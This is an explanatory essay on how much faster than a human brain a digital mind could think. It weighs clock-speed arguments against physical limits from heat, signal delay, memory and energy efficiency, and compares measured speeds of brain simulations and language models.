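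Meeting the second condition takes a lot of hardware. A machine with circuits for only a thousandth of the parallel work has to do that work in a thousand batches, so the total amount of work affects its speed. Ege Erdil's post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* uses evidence from real chips to argue against the clock comparison. A comment under it estimates that dedicated hardware could avoid batches and run an AI model one to two million times faster than the brain, taking the brain's rate as 1 to 2 kHz. This would require about 310,000 times the silicon in one H100. OpenAI's GPT-4 was rumoured at the time to run on 128 H100s, so the fast version would need about 2,400 times as much hardware.

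Sequential speed is also a poor substitute for parallel work when a task is large. Yudkowsky observed in 2008 that a 2 GHz processor can do about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week. A commenter on *True Sources of Disagreement* pointed out that this is fewer than the number of atoms in a gram of hydrogen. At one operation per atom, the processor would need almost ten million years.

The defenders have the better argument on the narrow question of how soon one step can follow another. The total number of operations determines how large and expensive the machine must be, and it limits speed only when the machine is too small. But the 10,000 figure describes what transistors permit, and no one has yet designed a computer that fast.

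### The argument from power density

One defender thought that clock speed mattered mainly as a sign of power density, which is how much power a device uses for its size. By a rough estimate, silicon has about 10,000 times the power density of the brain, and the defender thought it was no coincidence that clock speeds give the same ratio. On this view, evolution left the brain running far more slowly than physics allows, while engineers have pushed chips close to their limits. Anyone who got the brain's algorithms running on silicon at any speed would have plenty of room to make them faster.

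The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Yudkowsky and Soares chose 1,000 as an illustration, and a different number would not have matched. Power density measures how much energy goes in, but useful work also depends on how efficiently the device uses that energy. *Brain Efficiency*, a post by Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, estimates that a graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as the brain for similar computing. If so, a ten-thousandfold advantage in power density gives only about 330 times as much computing in the same space. This is a gain in throughput, so it makes a single thought faster only if the work can be spread across the whole chip.

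### Signal delay

One part of a machine can't respond to another until a signal arrives, however fast the transistors are. In an extract that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom asked how large a thinking system could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back in under 10 milliseconds. Nerve fibres carry spikes at no more than 120 metres per second, so a signal can travel at most 60 centimetres and back in that time. Bostrom's limit for a biological brain is therefore 0.11 cubic metres, the volume of a sphere 60 centimetres across.

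For an electronic system, he gives 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, about the size of a dwarf planet. That volume corresponds to signals travelling at about 70% of the speed of light, roughly their speed in optical fibre. At the full speed of light, the system could be 1,500 kilometres across.

These sizes are for a mind at human speed. A faster mind gets through 10 milliseconds of subjective time sooner, so its signals have less outside time in which to travel. At a speedup factor of a million, the 10 milliseconds shrink to 10 nanoseconds. Light covers 3 metres in that time, enough for a round trip across 1.5 metres. In general:

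greatest width = 1,500 kilometres ÷ speedup factor

A mind running at 10,000 times human speed could be up to 150 metres across, while one running at ten million times human speed could be no wider than 15 centimetres, about the length of a human brain. These widths are halved on circuit boards, where signals travel at about half the speed of light.

Some of the brain's signals take up to 100 milliseconds one way, so the brain doesn't need every round trip to take less than 10 milliseconds. If a mind could tolerate delays ten times longer, the machine could be ten times wider. Designers could also place the parts that exchange signals most often close together, as they are in the brain. The formula is a rough guide to when size starts to matter. A larger machine could still think at the same rate if its distant parts rarely had to wait for each other.

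*Brain Efficiency* points out that a signal travels about as far in one clock cycle of a computer as in the shortest interval between spikes in a brain. Cannell puts that interval at about a millisecond, in which a spike in a fast nerve fibre travels about 10 centimetres. A signal on a wire travels about the same distance in one cycle of a 1 GHz clock. The clock cycle is about a million times shorter than the spike interval, and the signal is about a million times faster, so a machine the size of a brain could run about a million times faster than a brain before wire delays limited it.

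### Energy and heat

A faster emulation also needs more power. It has to do a certain amount of computing for each subjective second, so at a thousand times human speed it does a thousand times as much computing per second of outside time. If the energy per operation stays the same, power rises in proportion to speed.

Cannell estimates that the brain uses 10 watts, half of Bostrom's figure, and has a top rate of about 1 kHz. An equally efficient artificial brain would use 10 kilowatts at 1 MHz and 10 megawatts at 1 GHz. Cannell also calculates that digital circuits running on the brain's very low voltages, around 70 millivolts, could still switch a thousand times faster than neurons do, so voltage isn't what keeps the brain slow.

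He also calculated the surface temperature of a brain-sized machine running at 1 GHz, assuming it lost heat only by radiation, and found that it would be far hotter than the surface of the sun. He took the brain's surface area to be 0.01 square metres, but a sphere with the volume he gives for the brain, 1,000 cubic centimetres, has almost five times that area. Correcting this would lower the temperature, but it would still be higher than that of the sun's surface.

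A critic objected that the formula hardly applies, because blood cools the brain and moving air or liquid cools a chip. Heat flows in proportion to the temperature difference, which is at most about 2.5 °C between the brain and its blood and would be about a hundred times larger with liquid nitrogen. Cannell answered that his temperatures only showed what would happen without such cooling. Liquid nitrogen doesn't save energy overall, because pumping the heat back out uses roughly as much energy as the computer can in principle save by running colder.

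Heat and signal delay together limit the machine's speed more tightly than either does alone. Spreading the machine out makes it easier to cool, but signals then have to travel farther. When the speedup factor rises tenfold, power rises tenfold and the maximum width falls to a tenth, which cuts the surface area to a hundredth. Each square metre then has to shed a thousand times as much heat. The table applies this calculation to a spherical machine that has the maximum width and is as efficient as the brain.

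| Speedup factor | Greatest width | Power | Heat per square metre of surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 1.5 km | 10 kW | 0.0014 W |
| 10⁴ | 150 m | 100 kW | 1.4 W |
| 10⁵ | 15 m | 1 MW | 1.4 kW |
| 10⁶ | 1.5 m | 10 MW | 1.4 MW |
| 10⁷ | 15 cm | 100 MW | 1,400 MW |

At a hundred thousand times human speed, the machine's surface would give off about as much heat as it would receive from full sunlight. At a million times, it would give off slightly more than the megawatt per square metre that Cannell gives for today's graphics chips. At ten million, cooling would have to be about a thousand times better than at a million. Running coolant through the inside of the machine would raise the speed limit, and slower signals would lower it, but a tenfold gain in speed requires so much more cooling that neither would change the limit much. For a machine with the brain's efficiency, the physical limit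 is probably around a million times human speed.

### Memory and the cost of moving data

Today's computers are nowhere near that efficient, mainly because they keep memory and processing apart, while neurons store information where they use it. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2008 post had already found the clock comparison unconvincing for this reason. A processor works at full speed only on data in its own small memory, about 2 megabytes in the commenter's example, and has to fetch anything else from off the chip.

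Cannell puts a number on the difference. A network the size of the brain has about 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths. Moving one bit across a nanometre of wire takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and the memory of a large graphics chip is about 3 centimetres, or 30 million nanometres, away:

10¹⁵ bits × 10⁻¹⁹ joules per nanometre × 3 × 10⁷ nanometres = 3,000 joules

That is the energy for reading every connection once. Reading them all 100 times per second, roughly the pace of the brain's steps, would take 300 kilowatts. The brain avoids most of this energy use because its synapses both store the connection strengths and do the multiplying, so only the neurons' signals have to travel. Cannell estimates that this is about 10,000 times more efficient, which would bring the 300 kilowatts down to 30 watts.

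Computer engineers reduce the fetching needed per task by fetching each connection strength once and using it for many tasks. Cannell expects that a brain-sized model would need about 1,000 graphics chips to hold it, and that the same chips could run about 1,000 copies of it together. This greatly increases throughput but does not make any one copy faster.

A single fast mind with this kind of memory would use 300 megawatts at 1,000 times human speed and 300 gigawatts at a million times, the output of about 300 large power stations. The extra energy use lowers the speed limit set by heat and delay by a much smaller factor, because heat per square metre grows with the cube of the speed. A machine that uses 30,000 times as much energy as the brain reaches the same heat per square metre at about one thirtieth of the speed. That would still allow a speedup of about 30,000, which would use about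 9 gigawatts.

Cannell attributes the brain's slowness to the same trade-off. A given amount of power can run a large memory slowly or a small memory quickly. An animal that learns over decades needs to store what it has learned, so it benefits more from the large, slow memory.

### How efficient the brain is

Yudkowsky described a brain that runs a million times faster without extra power, which is possible only if the human brain wastes nearly all the energy it uses. He put the waste at "something like half a million times", in a passage quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). Cannell replied that the brain is close to as energy-efficient as ordinary hardware can be. If Cannell is right, a mind can gain little speed without using more power.

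The usual benchmark for energy efficiency is Landauer's limit, the least heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit. The limit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 25 °C. Cannell's estimates of 200 trillion synapses, each active about once every two seconds, imply 100 trillion synaptic operations per second. At 10 watts, each operation uses 10⁻¹³ joules, about 35 million times Landauer's limit. By this measure, the brain is even less efficient than Yudkowsky thought.

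Cannell objects that a synaptic operation does far more than erase one bit. He argues that a reliable bit takes about 50 times the energy of Landauer's limit in any ordinary computer. A synapse also does something like a multiplication, using a flow of charged particles. In some cases the result is precise to about 8 bits, which takes around 100,000 particles because the flow is noisy. He estimates that the brain's synapses need at least 0.1 to 1 watt in total and its wiring up to about 1 watt more. The brain's actual 10 watts would then be within about a factor of ten of the minimum.

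*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by a writer who uses the name DaemonicSigil, disputes each step. A computer can in principle recover most of the energy that held a bit in place, so reliability need not consume extra energy. Physics doesn't require a machine to multiply with noisy currents, either. The minimum energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally is under 0.32 electronvolts (a very small unit of energy), compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's account. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

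Cannell replied that he meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of each bit as heat, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. He added that computers that recover this energy may never be practical at room temperature, and that hardly anyone is working on them. DaemonicSigil had anticipated this defence and considered it a different kind of claim, because a limit that depends on today's wires lasts only until someone builds better ones, perhaps with superconductors, while limits from thermodynamics will probably survive any invention. *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* also rejects his claim that the wires on current chips are already near their best.

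Two specialists support the view that the brain is far from the fundamental limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation comes close to Landauer's limit. Nerves have many moving parts and seem to spend energy on redundancy to stay reliable. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) records a similar opinion about the machinery that sends a single bit along a nerve fibre, although Wolpert noted that some processes in living cells are very efficient. Neither opinion contradicts Cannell's narrower claim about conventional hardware.

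*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), a post about a $250 prize for checking Cannell's work, includes the further objection that the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms is no measure of how efficiently the brain computes. An emulation has to reproduce what the synapses do, so Cannell's minimum applies fairly directly to one that runs on conventional hardware. An AI system that reached the same conclusions with a shorter computation could use less energy, but nobody knows how much shorter that computation could be.

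Cannell has some evidence that a digital mind could not use far fewer sequential steps than the brain. People can recognise what they see in a hundred steps or fewer, so he thinks the brain already uses close to the minimum number. He concludes that a superintelligence on ordinary hardware could not think much faster than an artificial brain on the same hardware at the same clock speed, though either machine could be a million times faster than a person. His evidence comes from vision, which evolution has had a very long time to improve. He thinks the brain is probably inefficient at newer tasks, such as multiplying large numbers.

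### Hanson's top cheap speed

Hanson's "top cheap speed" is the highest speed at which the cost of an emulation is still nearly proportional to its speed. Up to that point, a mind that runs twice as fast costs about twice as much, because the brain's work divides easily among parallel processors. A mind can run faster than that, but each further gain in speed costs more than the last. *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, estimates the top cheap speed in two ways.

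The first estimate uses signal speeds. Human nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, and circuit boards carry them at about half the speed of light, which is about 1.25 million to 300 million times faster. If signal delay is the main obstacle and the emulation is as large as a brain, this ratio is the maximum speedup. A smaller emulation could run proportionally faster. The lower end of the range is safer to use because a faithful emulation has to preserve the relative timing of all its signals, including the fastest ones, which gain the least from the switch to electronics.

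Hanson's second estimate uses a neuron's reaction time, which he puts at 20 milliseconds or more. The fastest circuits he knew of could switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second, about ten billion times faster. If a parallel program needed 10,000 of these cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, it would finish in 15 billionths of a second, and the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson thinks this is feasible because quite complex parallel programs can run in 10,000 cycles.

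He allows ten times as much for a neuron's work as Yudkowsky and Soares do, yet his estimated speedup is a hundred times higher, mostly because he uses the switching time of a record-setting circuit. In a processor, each clock cycle has to leave time for many switches in a row. With a 1 GHz clock, 10,000 cycles would take 10 microseconds, and the speedup would fall to 2,000.

| Estimate | Electronic part | Biological part | Steps in sequence | Speedup |
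|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2 GHz clock | 200 Hz firing | 1 | 10 million |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 1 GHz clock | 100 Hz firing | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Hanson, fastest circuits | 1.5 trillionths of a second | 20 ms reaction | 10,000 | about 1 million |
| Hanson's allowance, ordinary clock | 1 GHz clock | 20 ms reaction | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Hanson, signals | half the speed of light | 0.5 to 120 m/s | none | 1 million to 300 million |

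Hanson warns that the top cheap speed could be lower if energy and cooling make the fastest circuits unprofitable. The calculations above suggest that they would, since an emulation running a million times faster than the brain would need 10 megawatts even with the brain's efficiency, and far more with present designs. How fast people would choose to run minds below the limit depends on prices and uses, which these figures don't cover.

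### Whether human speed is a physical limit

A 1 GHz chip would be limited to human speed only if each 10-millisecond step in the brain took ten million cycles, all in sequence. That is 10,000 times as many as Yudkowsky and Soares allow and 1,000 times as many as Hanson allows. The critics who spoke of billions of operations were counting the total, most of which a large enough machine could do in parallel. Signal delay and heat also leave room for speeds tens of thousands of times human speed, even with wasteful memory. The clock-speed argument is a poor predictor of how fast a particular AI system will think, but it is good evidence that physics permits minds much faster than human ones.

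Cannell's work suggests that human speed is close to the limit for a mind that uses only as much power as the brain. If the brain uses 10 watts and no conventional machine could do the same computing at the same speed on less than 1 or 2, then a human-like mind on 10 watts could run at most five to ten times faster than a person. A digital mind can run faster than that by drawing more power. One reader commenting on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out that birds may use less energy per mile than jets, but jets fly faster and carry more passengers. Cannell accepted that energy would not be a tight constraint on early human-level AI, though he expected it to become a larger share of the cost.

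## Brain simulations timed against living brains

The calculations so far give speeds that physics would allow. Neuroscientists have also timed real machines running models of nervous tissue, and the results range from about 120 times slower than life to 10,000 times faster. The slow results come from large or detailed models, and the fastest from small, simple circuits. A real-time factor above 1 means that a simulation ran slower than life.

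### What happens in one time step

Most large simulations use a simple model neuron called "leaky integrate-and-fire". Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, used it for the brain of a fruit fly. Each neuron has a voltage *v* and an incoming signal *g*, which change according to two equations:

d*v*/d*t* = (*v*₀ − *v* + *g*) ÷ 20 ms

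d*g*/d*t* = −*g* ÷ 5 ms

Here *v*₀ is the resting voltage. The signal pushes the voltage up or down, and both drift back towards rest. When the voltage rises 7 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires, the signal and voltage reset, and the neuron does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. That pause keeps a model neuron below about 450 spikes per second of model time.

A digital computer can't follow these equations continuously, so it advances in steps, usually of 0.1 or 1 millisecond of brain time. In each step:

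1. The computer updates the voltage and signal of every neuron and notes which neurons have fired.
2. It looks up the connections of each neuron that fired and sends messages to the processors that hold the receiving neurons.
3. When a spike is due to arrive, it adds the strength of the connection to the receiving neuron's signal.
4. All the processors wait until the last one has finished, because a spike that arrived late could change what happens next.

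The slowest processor therefore limits the simulation's speed, and adding faster ones doesn't help. Linssen and Koene (2025) note in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that halving the length of the time step typically doubles the amount of computing and improves accuracy up to a point.

To run in real time with steps of 0.1 milliseconds, a brain simulation has to finish 10,000 steps per second, or one every 100 microseconds. At a hundred times real time, it has 1 microsecond per step. Faster arithmetic would not remove the delays in sending messages between computers or starting work on graphics chips (GPUs). Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) point out in *Constructive community race* that a message takes about 5 microseconds to cross an older supercomputer network and 0.5 microseconds to cross a modern one. On GPUs, each batch of work takes at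 least 2.5 microseconds to start, and one popular program starts four batches per step, which alone limits it to about ten times real time.

More spikes also slow a simulation down, because it has to deliver each one to every neuron that the sender connects to. A cell firing at 200 Hz creates as much of this work as 200 similarly connected cells firing once a second. The simulation's speed therefore depends on the average firing rate and hardly at all on the 200 Hz peak.

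Wang, Theilman and colleagues measured this effect on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are "neuromorphic", meaning that their design imitates networks of neurons. The team first stimulated about 20 taste neurons that respond to sugar. Only 0.3% of the fly's 140,000 neurons became active, and one second of brain time took 0.054 seconds, almost 19 times faster than life. The team then made all the neurons fire at random, with connections so weak that the spikes had almost no effect on the cells they reached. One second of brain time took 0.28 seconds at an average firing rate of 1 Hz, 0.95 seconds at 5 Hz and 5.8 seconds at 40 Hz, which is slower than life.

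Longer time steps helped mainly when the network was quiet. Lengthening the step from 0.1 to 1 millisecond cut the sugar run to 0.012 seconds but the 40 Hz run only to 4.8 seconds, because there were just as many spikes to deliver. Brian 2, a standard program for ordinary processors, took 10 seconds at 0.5 Hz and 14 seconds at 40 Hz, so it evidently spends most of its time on work it has to do whether or not neurons fire.

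### A model the size of a human brain

The largest run, at Fudan University in Shanghai, simulated 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2024, *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*). One second of brain time took 65 seconds to simulate when the neurons fired at an average of about 7 Hz, 78.8 seconds at 15 Hz and 118.8 seconds at 30 Hz. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025), which summarises the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025, describes the run as 120 times slower than real time. That matches the 30 Hz case.

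A real-time factor of 65 is a speedup factor of about 0.015, so eight hours of brain activity would take about three weeks to simulate. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the model simulated about five minutes of brain activity, or around ten hours of computing at the slowest rate. This fits Sandberg and Bostrom's forecast that early emulations would be slow, though a simplified model can only partly support it.

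Arithmetic probably took up only a small part of the 65 seconds. Schons estimates that a digital neuron and its synapses usually need 1 to 10 million operations per second of brain time, or roughly 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations for 86 billion neurons. At the cluster's theoretical peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, the arithmetic would have taken between 0.6 and 6 seconds. Real programs rarely reach the peak, but Lu and colleagues also name spike messages and memory access as the main bottlenecks, which makes their run a measured example of the data-movement problem Cannell described.

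They reduced the traffic by placing neurons that exchange many spikes on the same GPU. They also divided the GPUs into groups and sent messages between groups through a "bridge" GPU, so each GPU contacted far fewer others. These changes cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half.

A fourfold rise in firing rate less than doubled the computing time. If the trend between 7 and 15 Hz continued at lower rates, the simulation would still take about 50 of its 65 seconds with no neurons firing. Running it at the living brain's average rate of about 1 Hz would therefore have saved only about ten seconds. The lower rate would make a much larger difference on hardware like Loihi 2.

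The model is far simpler than a brain. Lu and colleagues scanned the brain of a team member, Jianfeng Feng, and divided the image into 23,863 small blocks. They gave each block a number of neurons in proportion to its grey matter. They then used the scan to estimate how likely blocks were to be connected, and the computer chose connections at random according to those probabilities. The model has about 560 synapses per neuron. A human brain has about 2,000 by the count given earlier, or as many as 10,000 according to the team. The model also has no signal delays and no learning. The team estimates that ten times as many synapses per neuron would require about nine times the hardware.

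### Mice, flies and a square millimetre of cortex

A simulation on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, had fewer neurons than the Fudan model but more detail in each. Researchers at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo led the work with the Allen Institute in Seattle. The university (2025) reports that the simulation had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, representing the whole cortex of a mouse. In *Simulation of How Brain Works*, Liarokapis (2025) explains that the program treats each neuron as a branching tree of compartments, each with its own voltage, and that one second of brain time took about 32 seconds to simulate. The Fudan model had almost 10,000 times as many neurons but took only about twice as long. The machines differ, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much computing a detailed neuron can use.

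Fly models can use real wiring, because researchers have traced the connections of a whole fly brain under the microscope. *FPGAFly* (Ye, 2026) simulated the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, on a single FPGA, a cheap chip whose circuits the user can rearrange. Simulating 0.1 seconds of fly time took 0.087 seconds on average, a real-time factor of 0.87.

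That chip has a clock speed of 80 MHz. Dividing this by the 200 Hz firing rate suggests a speed 400,000 times that of a living brain, but the simulation ran only 1.15 times faster than one. The clock comparison fails here because the chip is much too small to do all the brain's parallel work at once. Each of its 42 circuits for updating neurons has to serve about 4,000 neurons in every step, and the chip must also deliver the spikes.

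The most thorough comparison of machines uses a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. When neuroscientists published the model in 2014, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. Senk and colleagues collected later times for the same task. In 2018, a cluster of ordinary processors took 2.5 seconds, and SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine with many small processors, took 20 seconds. Better software cut SpiNNaker's time to exactly 1 second in 2019. A single GPU took 0.7 seconds in 2021, two computers with ordinary processors took 0.53 seconds in 2022, and a cluster of 35 FPGAs took 0.05 seconds in 2023, which is 20 times as fast as a living brain.

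The Fudan cluster shows the difference between latency and throughput. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, estimate that the wafer-scale hardware delivers 19 billion spikes to synapses per second. At 7 Hz, the Fudan cluster delivered about 5 trillion, over 250 times as many. Yet measured against biological speed, it ran 1,300 times slower than the wafer-scale hardware because it had much more brain to simulate. Larger models of the cortex show the same effect, and one of a monkey's visual system, with 32 linked areas, still runs far slower than real time.

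### Analogue circuits

BrainScaleS-1, a machine built at Heidelberg University, doesn't use time steps. Each model neuron is an electrical circuit whose voltage changes as the equations describe, so the machine doesn't have to calculate it. The circuits are much smaller than biological neurons and typically run 10,000 times faster, so a model neuron that fires at 200 Hz in simulated time sends 2 million spikes per second in real time. Schmidt and colleagues used the machine to simulate more than a year of activity in a cortical circuit in 53 minutes.

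The speed does not depend on the size of the network, but the network has to fit on the machine. A silicon wafer 20 centimetres across holds about 200,000 neuron circuits and 43 million synapses. To give a neuron a realistic number of inputs, users have to join several neuron circuits, which leaves fewer neurons. Some connections also cannot be routed across the wafer, a problem that *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) addresses. Schmidt and colleagues therefore cut the cortical circuit from 80,000 neurons to 7,712, and from 300 million synapses to 2.4 million. They strengthened the remaining synapses to make up for the lost input.

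The hardware supports learning, but this network did not learn, so its year consisted of stable activity in a fixed circuit. The firing rates resembled those of an ordinary simulation of the same reduced network, though individual neurons did not behave identically. In a second test network, the analogue version differed from the simulation at high firing rates because some circuits had reached their limits.

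Setting up the machine also takes time. Loading a new network takes about a minute. After that, changing the inputs or synapse strengths and simulating 10 seconds of brain time takes about 10 seconds in total, of which the simulation itself takes a thousandth of a second. So for short experiments, a machine that runs 10,000 times faster than a living brain is no faster overall.

| Model | Neurons | Connections | Detail | Real-time factor |
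|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain, 14,012 GPUs (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | simple neurons, wiring estimated from a scan | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku (Liarokapis) | 9 million | 26 billion | neurons with many compartments | about 32 |
| Fly brain, ordinary processor (Wang, Theilman and colleagues) | 140,000 | 15 million | simple neurons, traced wiring | 4.4 to 14 |
| Fly brain, 12 Loihi 2 chips (Wang, Theilman and colleagues) | 140,000 | 15 million | the same, with rounded connection strengths | 0.054 to 5.8 |
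| Fly brain and nerve cord, one FPGA (Ye) | 166,700 | 25.6 million | simple neurons, traced wiring | 0.87 |
| Cortical circuit, 35 FPGAs (Senk and colleagues) | about 80,000 | 300 million | simple neurons, random wiring | 0.05 |
| Reduced cortical circuit, BrainScaleS-1 (Schmidt and colleagues) | 7,712 | 2.4 million | analogue neurons, no learning | 0.0001 |

The last two rows are strong evidence that human speed is not a physical limit on networks of spiking neurons. They don't show that a whole brain could run that fast, since the fastest circuit has about a ten-millionth as many neurons as a human brain.

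### The speed of machinery

None of these models is a working mind. The human-scale model comes closest to doing a human task. Feng rated how pleasant he found a series of pictures while a scanner recorded his brain. Lu and colleagues worked out what input would reproduce the recorded activity in his visual cortex, then gave the model that input instead of the pictures and let the activity spread. A separate statistical formula, trained on Feng's real brain activity, converted the model's activity into ratings. Over 30 pictures, these ratings correlated with Feng's own at 0.575, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

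The fly models do less than a living fly. In Ye's test, the simulated nervous system received images of handwritten digits, and a separately trained program named 87% of them correctly from the activity of 554 neurons. The original sugar experiment reproduced part of a feeding response, but Schons notes that most of the virtual brain stayed silent and that the model could not fly, socialise or learn. The mouse model lacks learning, chemical signals that adjust whole regions, and detailed input from the senses, according to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, who helped make the model, told GeekWire that the run proved only that simulations of this size are technically possible, and that making them realistic would require far more experimental data.

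The main obstacle to a real emulation is missing data. According to Schons's guide, researchers have complete wiring maps for only nine worms and two fruit flies. The best recordings of a worm capture about half of its roughly 300 neurons. Linssen and Koene argue that an emulation should have to match the original person's skills and behaviour as well as their neural firing, a test that no existing model could take.

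These simulations do no measurable thinking, so their real-time factors measure only how quickly current machines update neurons and deliver spikes. A faithful emulation might run more slowly on the same hardware, because learning and detailed neurons both add computation, or faster, if some of the detail proved unnecessary. The 65-second figure is therefore a poor forecast of how fast the first emulated person would think, even before accounting for better hardware and its cost.

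### Whether anything happens at real time

Simulations of the cortical circuit went from running slower than real time to running faster, with no change in what they computed. The equations don't refer to an outside clock, so a digital simulation goes through the same states whether each step takes a microsecond or an hour. Senk and colleagues consider a version's speed only if it reproduces the same firing statistics as the others, and versions both slower and faster than real time have done so. They describe the real-time barrier as "psychologically important" to the researchers trying to break it.

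SpiNNaker reached a factor of exactly 1 because its designers built it to keep pace with an outside clock. After the software improvements, it computed every 0.1-millisecond step in 0.1 milliseconds and kept this up for 12 hours. Two other machines in Ye's comparison also have factors of exactly 1, probably for the same reason. Digital minds might likewise start at human speed if engineers chose that speed, but the hardware wouldn't require it.

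Engineers have a good reason to run a simulation in real time when it controls a robot or exchanges signals with living tissue, because a slower one would react too late. It also has to be fast enough at every moment, not just on average. Ye's fly simulation ran faster than real time on average, but about 8% of the steps in one test took too long, and a continuous stream of all-white images made the whole simulation 8% slower than real time. Ye plans to reduce these delays before connecting the model to sensors and a robot.

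For other research, Senk and colleagues see good reason to run simulations faster than real time. Learning and development take minutes, hours or longer, and scientists often need one result before designing the next experiment. A faster digital simulation can still work with a robot because it can pause after each step until the outside world catches up. An analogue circuit can't do this because it doesn't run in steps. If BrainScaleS-1 controlled a robot arm at its usual speed, a one-second movement would last almost three hours in the network's own time.

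## Measured speeds of language models

Language models, unlike today's brain simulations, answer questions and write programs, so their speeds come closer to measuring the speed of a mind. By most measures they are within a factor of 100 of human speed, a far smaller gap than the ten-million-fold ratio between chip clock speeds and neural firing rates.

### From clock cycles to tokens

Ege Erdil explained this gap in early 2024, in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. A chip has to work through all of a language model's layers to produce one token, and at each layer it multiplies large grids of numbers called matrices. Erdil estimated how long this takes on the A100, an Nvidia chip with a clock speed of 1.41 GHz.

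One clock cycle on this chip lasts less than a billionth of a second, but very little gets done in it. Fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. With these and other delays, the chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 cycles, to multiply two matrices of any size. Keeping most of its circuits busy requires larger matrices, which take about 100 microseconds. Erdil assumed a model with about 100 layers and two multiplications per layer, one after the other:

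100 microseconds × 200 multiplications = 20 milliseconds per token

1 second ÷ 20 milliseconds = 50 tokens per second

Each token therefore takes about 28 million clock cycles. Yudkowsky and Soares allowed 1,000 cycles per spike in calculating the speed that transistors make possible. Erdil was calculating how fast companies could run models on the chips they had.

Erdil went further and argued that models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second, about the same as an H100 chip, and that a model does 10¹¹ to 10¹² per token. By those figures, a model writing 50 tokens per second did between 1/200 and 1/20 as much arithmetic per second as a brain.

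That comparison measures the amount of work, but someone waiting for an answer cares about how soon it arrives. One critic pointed out that 50 tokens per second is about five lines of code per second, or 18,000 lines an hour, perhaps a hundred times what a programmer writes. Erdil agreed that models could be faster at particular tasks, but replied that, by the same reasoning, a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. Erdil's calculation gives good reason to reject the factor of ten million, but it doesn't rule out that models wrote faster than people.

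### What has changed since 2024

The figure of 50 tokens per second assumes that each multiplication takes 100 microseconds, which is how long it takes when a company wants good value from its chips. If each one took Erdil's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, 200 of them would take 0.9 milliseconds, and the model could write about 1,100 tokens per second. The company would have to spread the model over many chips and leave most of their circuits idle, and the chips would lose some time exchanging results.

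A slightly more general formula shows where engineers can gain speed:

tokens per second = tokens per pass ÷ (steps per pass × time per step)

A pass is one trip through all the layers. Smaller models have fewer or lighter steps, and specialised chips make each step shorter. Cerebras, for example, builds a processor from a whole wafer of silicon, and Groq keeps a model's connection strengths in memory on the chip itself. Gwern, in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, cites a speed of 1,500 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on Cerebras hardware. (Parameters are the connection strengths that a model learns.)

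The third method, speculative decoding, produces several tokens per pass. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. The large model can check them together because it already has a candidate for every position, whereas it would have to write them one at a time. It keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects. The checking rule ensures that the text is as good as if the large model had written it alone.

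Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) describes a version in which the small model guesses a whole block of tokens at once. Xiaomi also stored most of the large model's parameters in 4 bits each, which left less data to move. With these changes, a trillion-parameter model generated more than 1,000 tokens per second in June 2026 on one server with eight ordinary GPUs.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures the speeds that customers get. The table draws mainly on its *LLM Leaderboard* from late October 2026, and on its *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* for a model that came out in November. The scores are from the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of difficult tests. EconoTimes' *Same-Rack Test Records 848 Tokens per Second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* (2026) supplies one laboratory result, for a single user with a whole rack of Nvidia chips.

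| Tokens per second | Model | Index score | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | large models in general | none | estimate, early 2024 (Erdil) |
| 79 | GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 57 | Artificial Analysis, October 2026 |
| 83 | Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 59 | the same |
| 103 | Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort | 65 | Artificial Analysis, November 2026 |
| 146 | Muse Wonder, maximum effort | 43 | Artificial Analysis, October 2026 |
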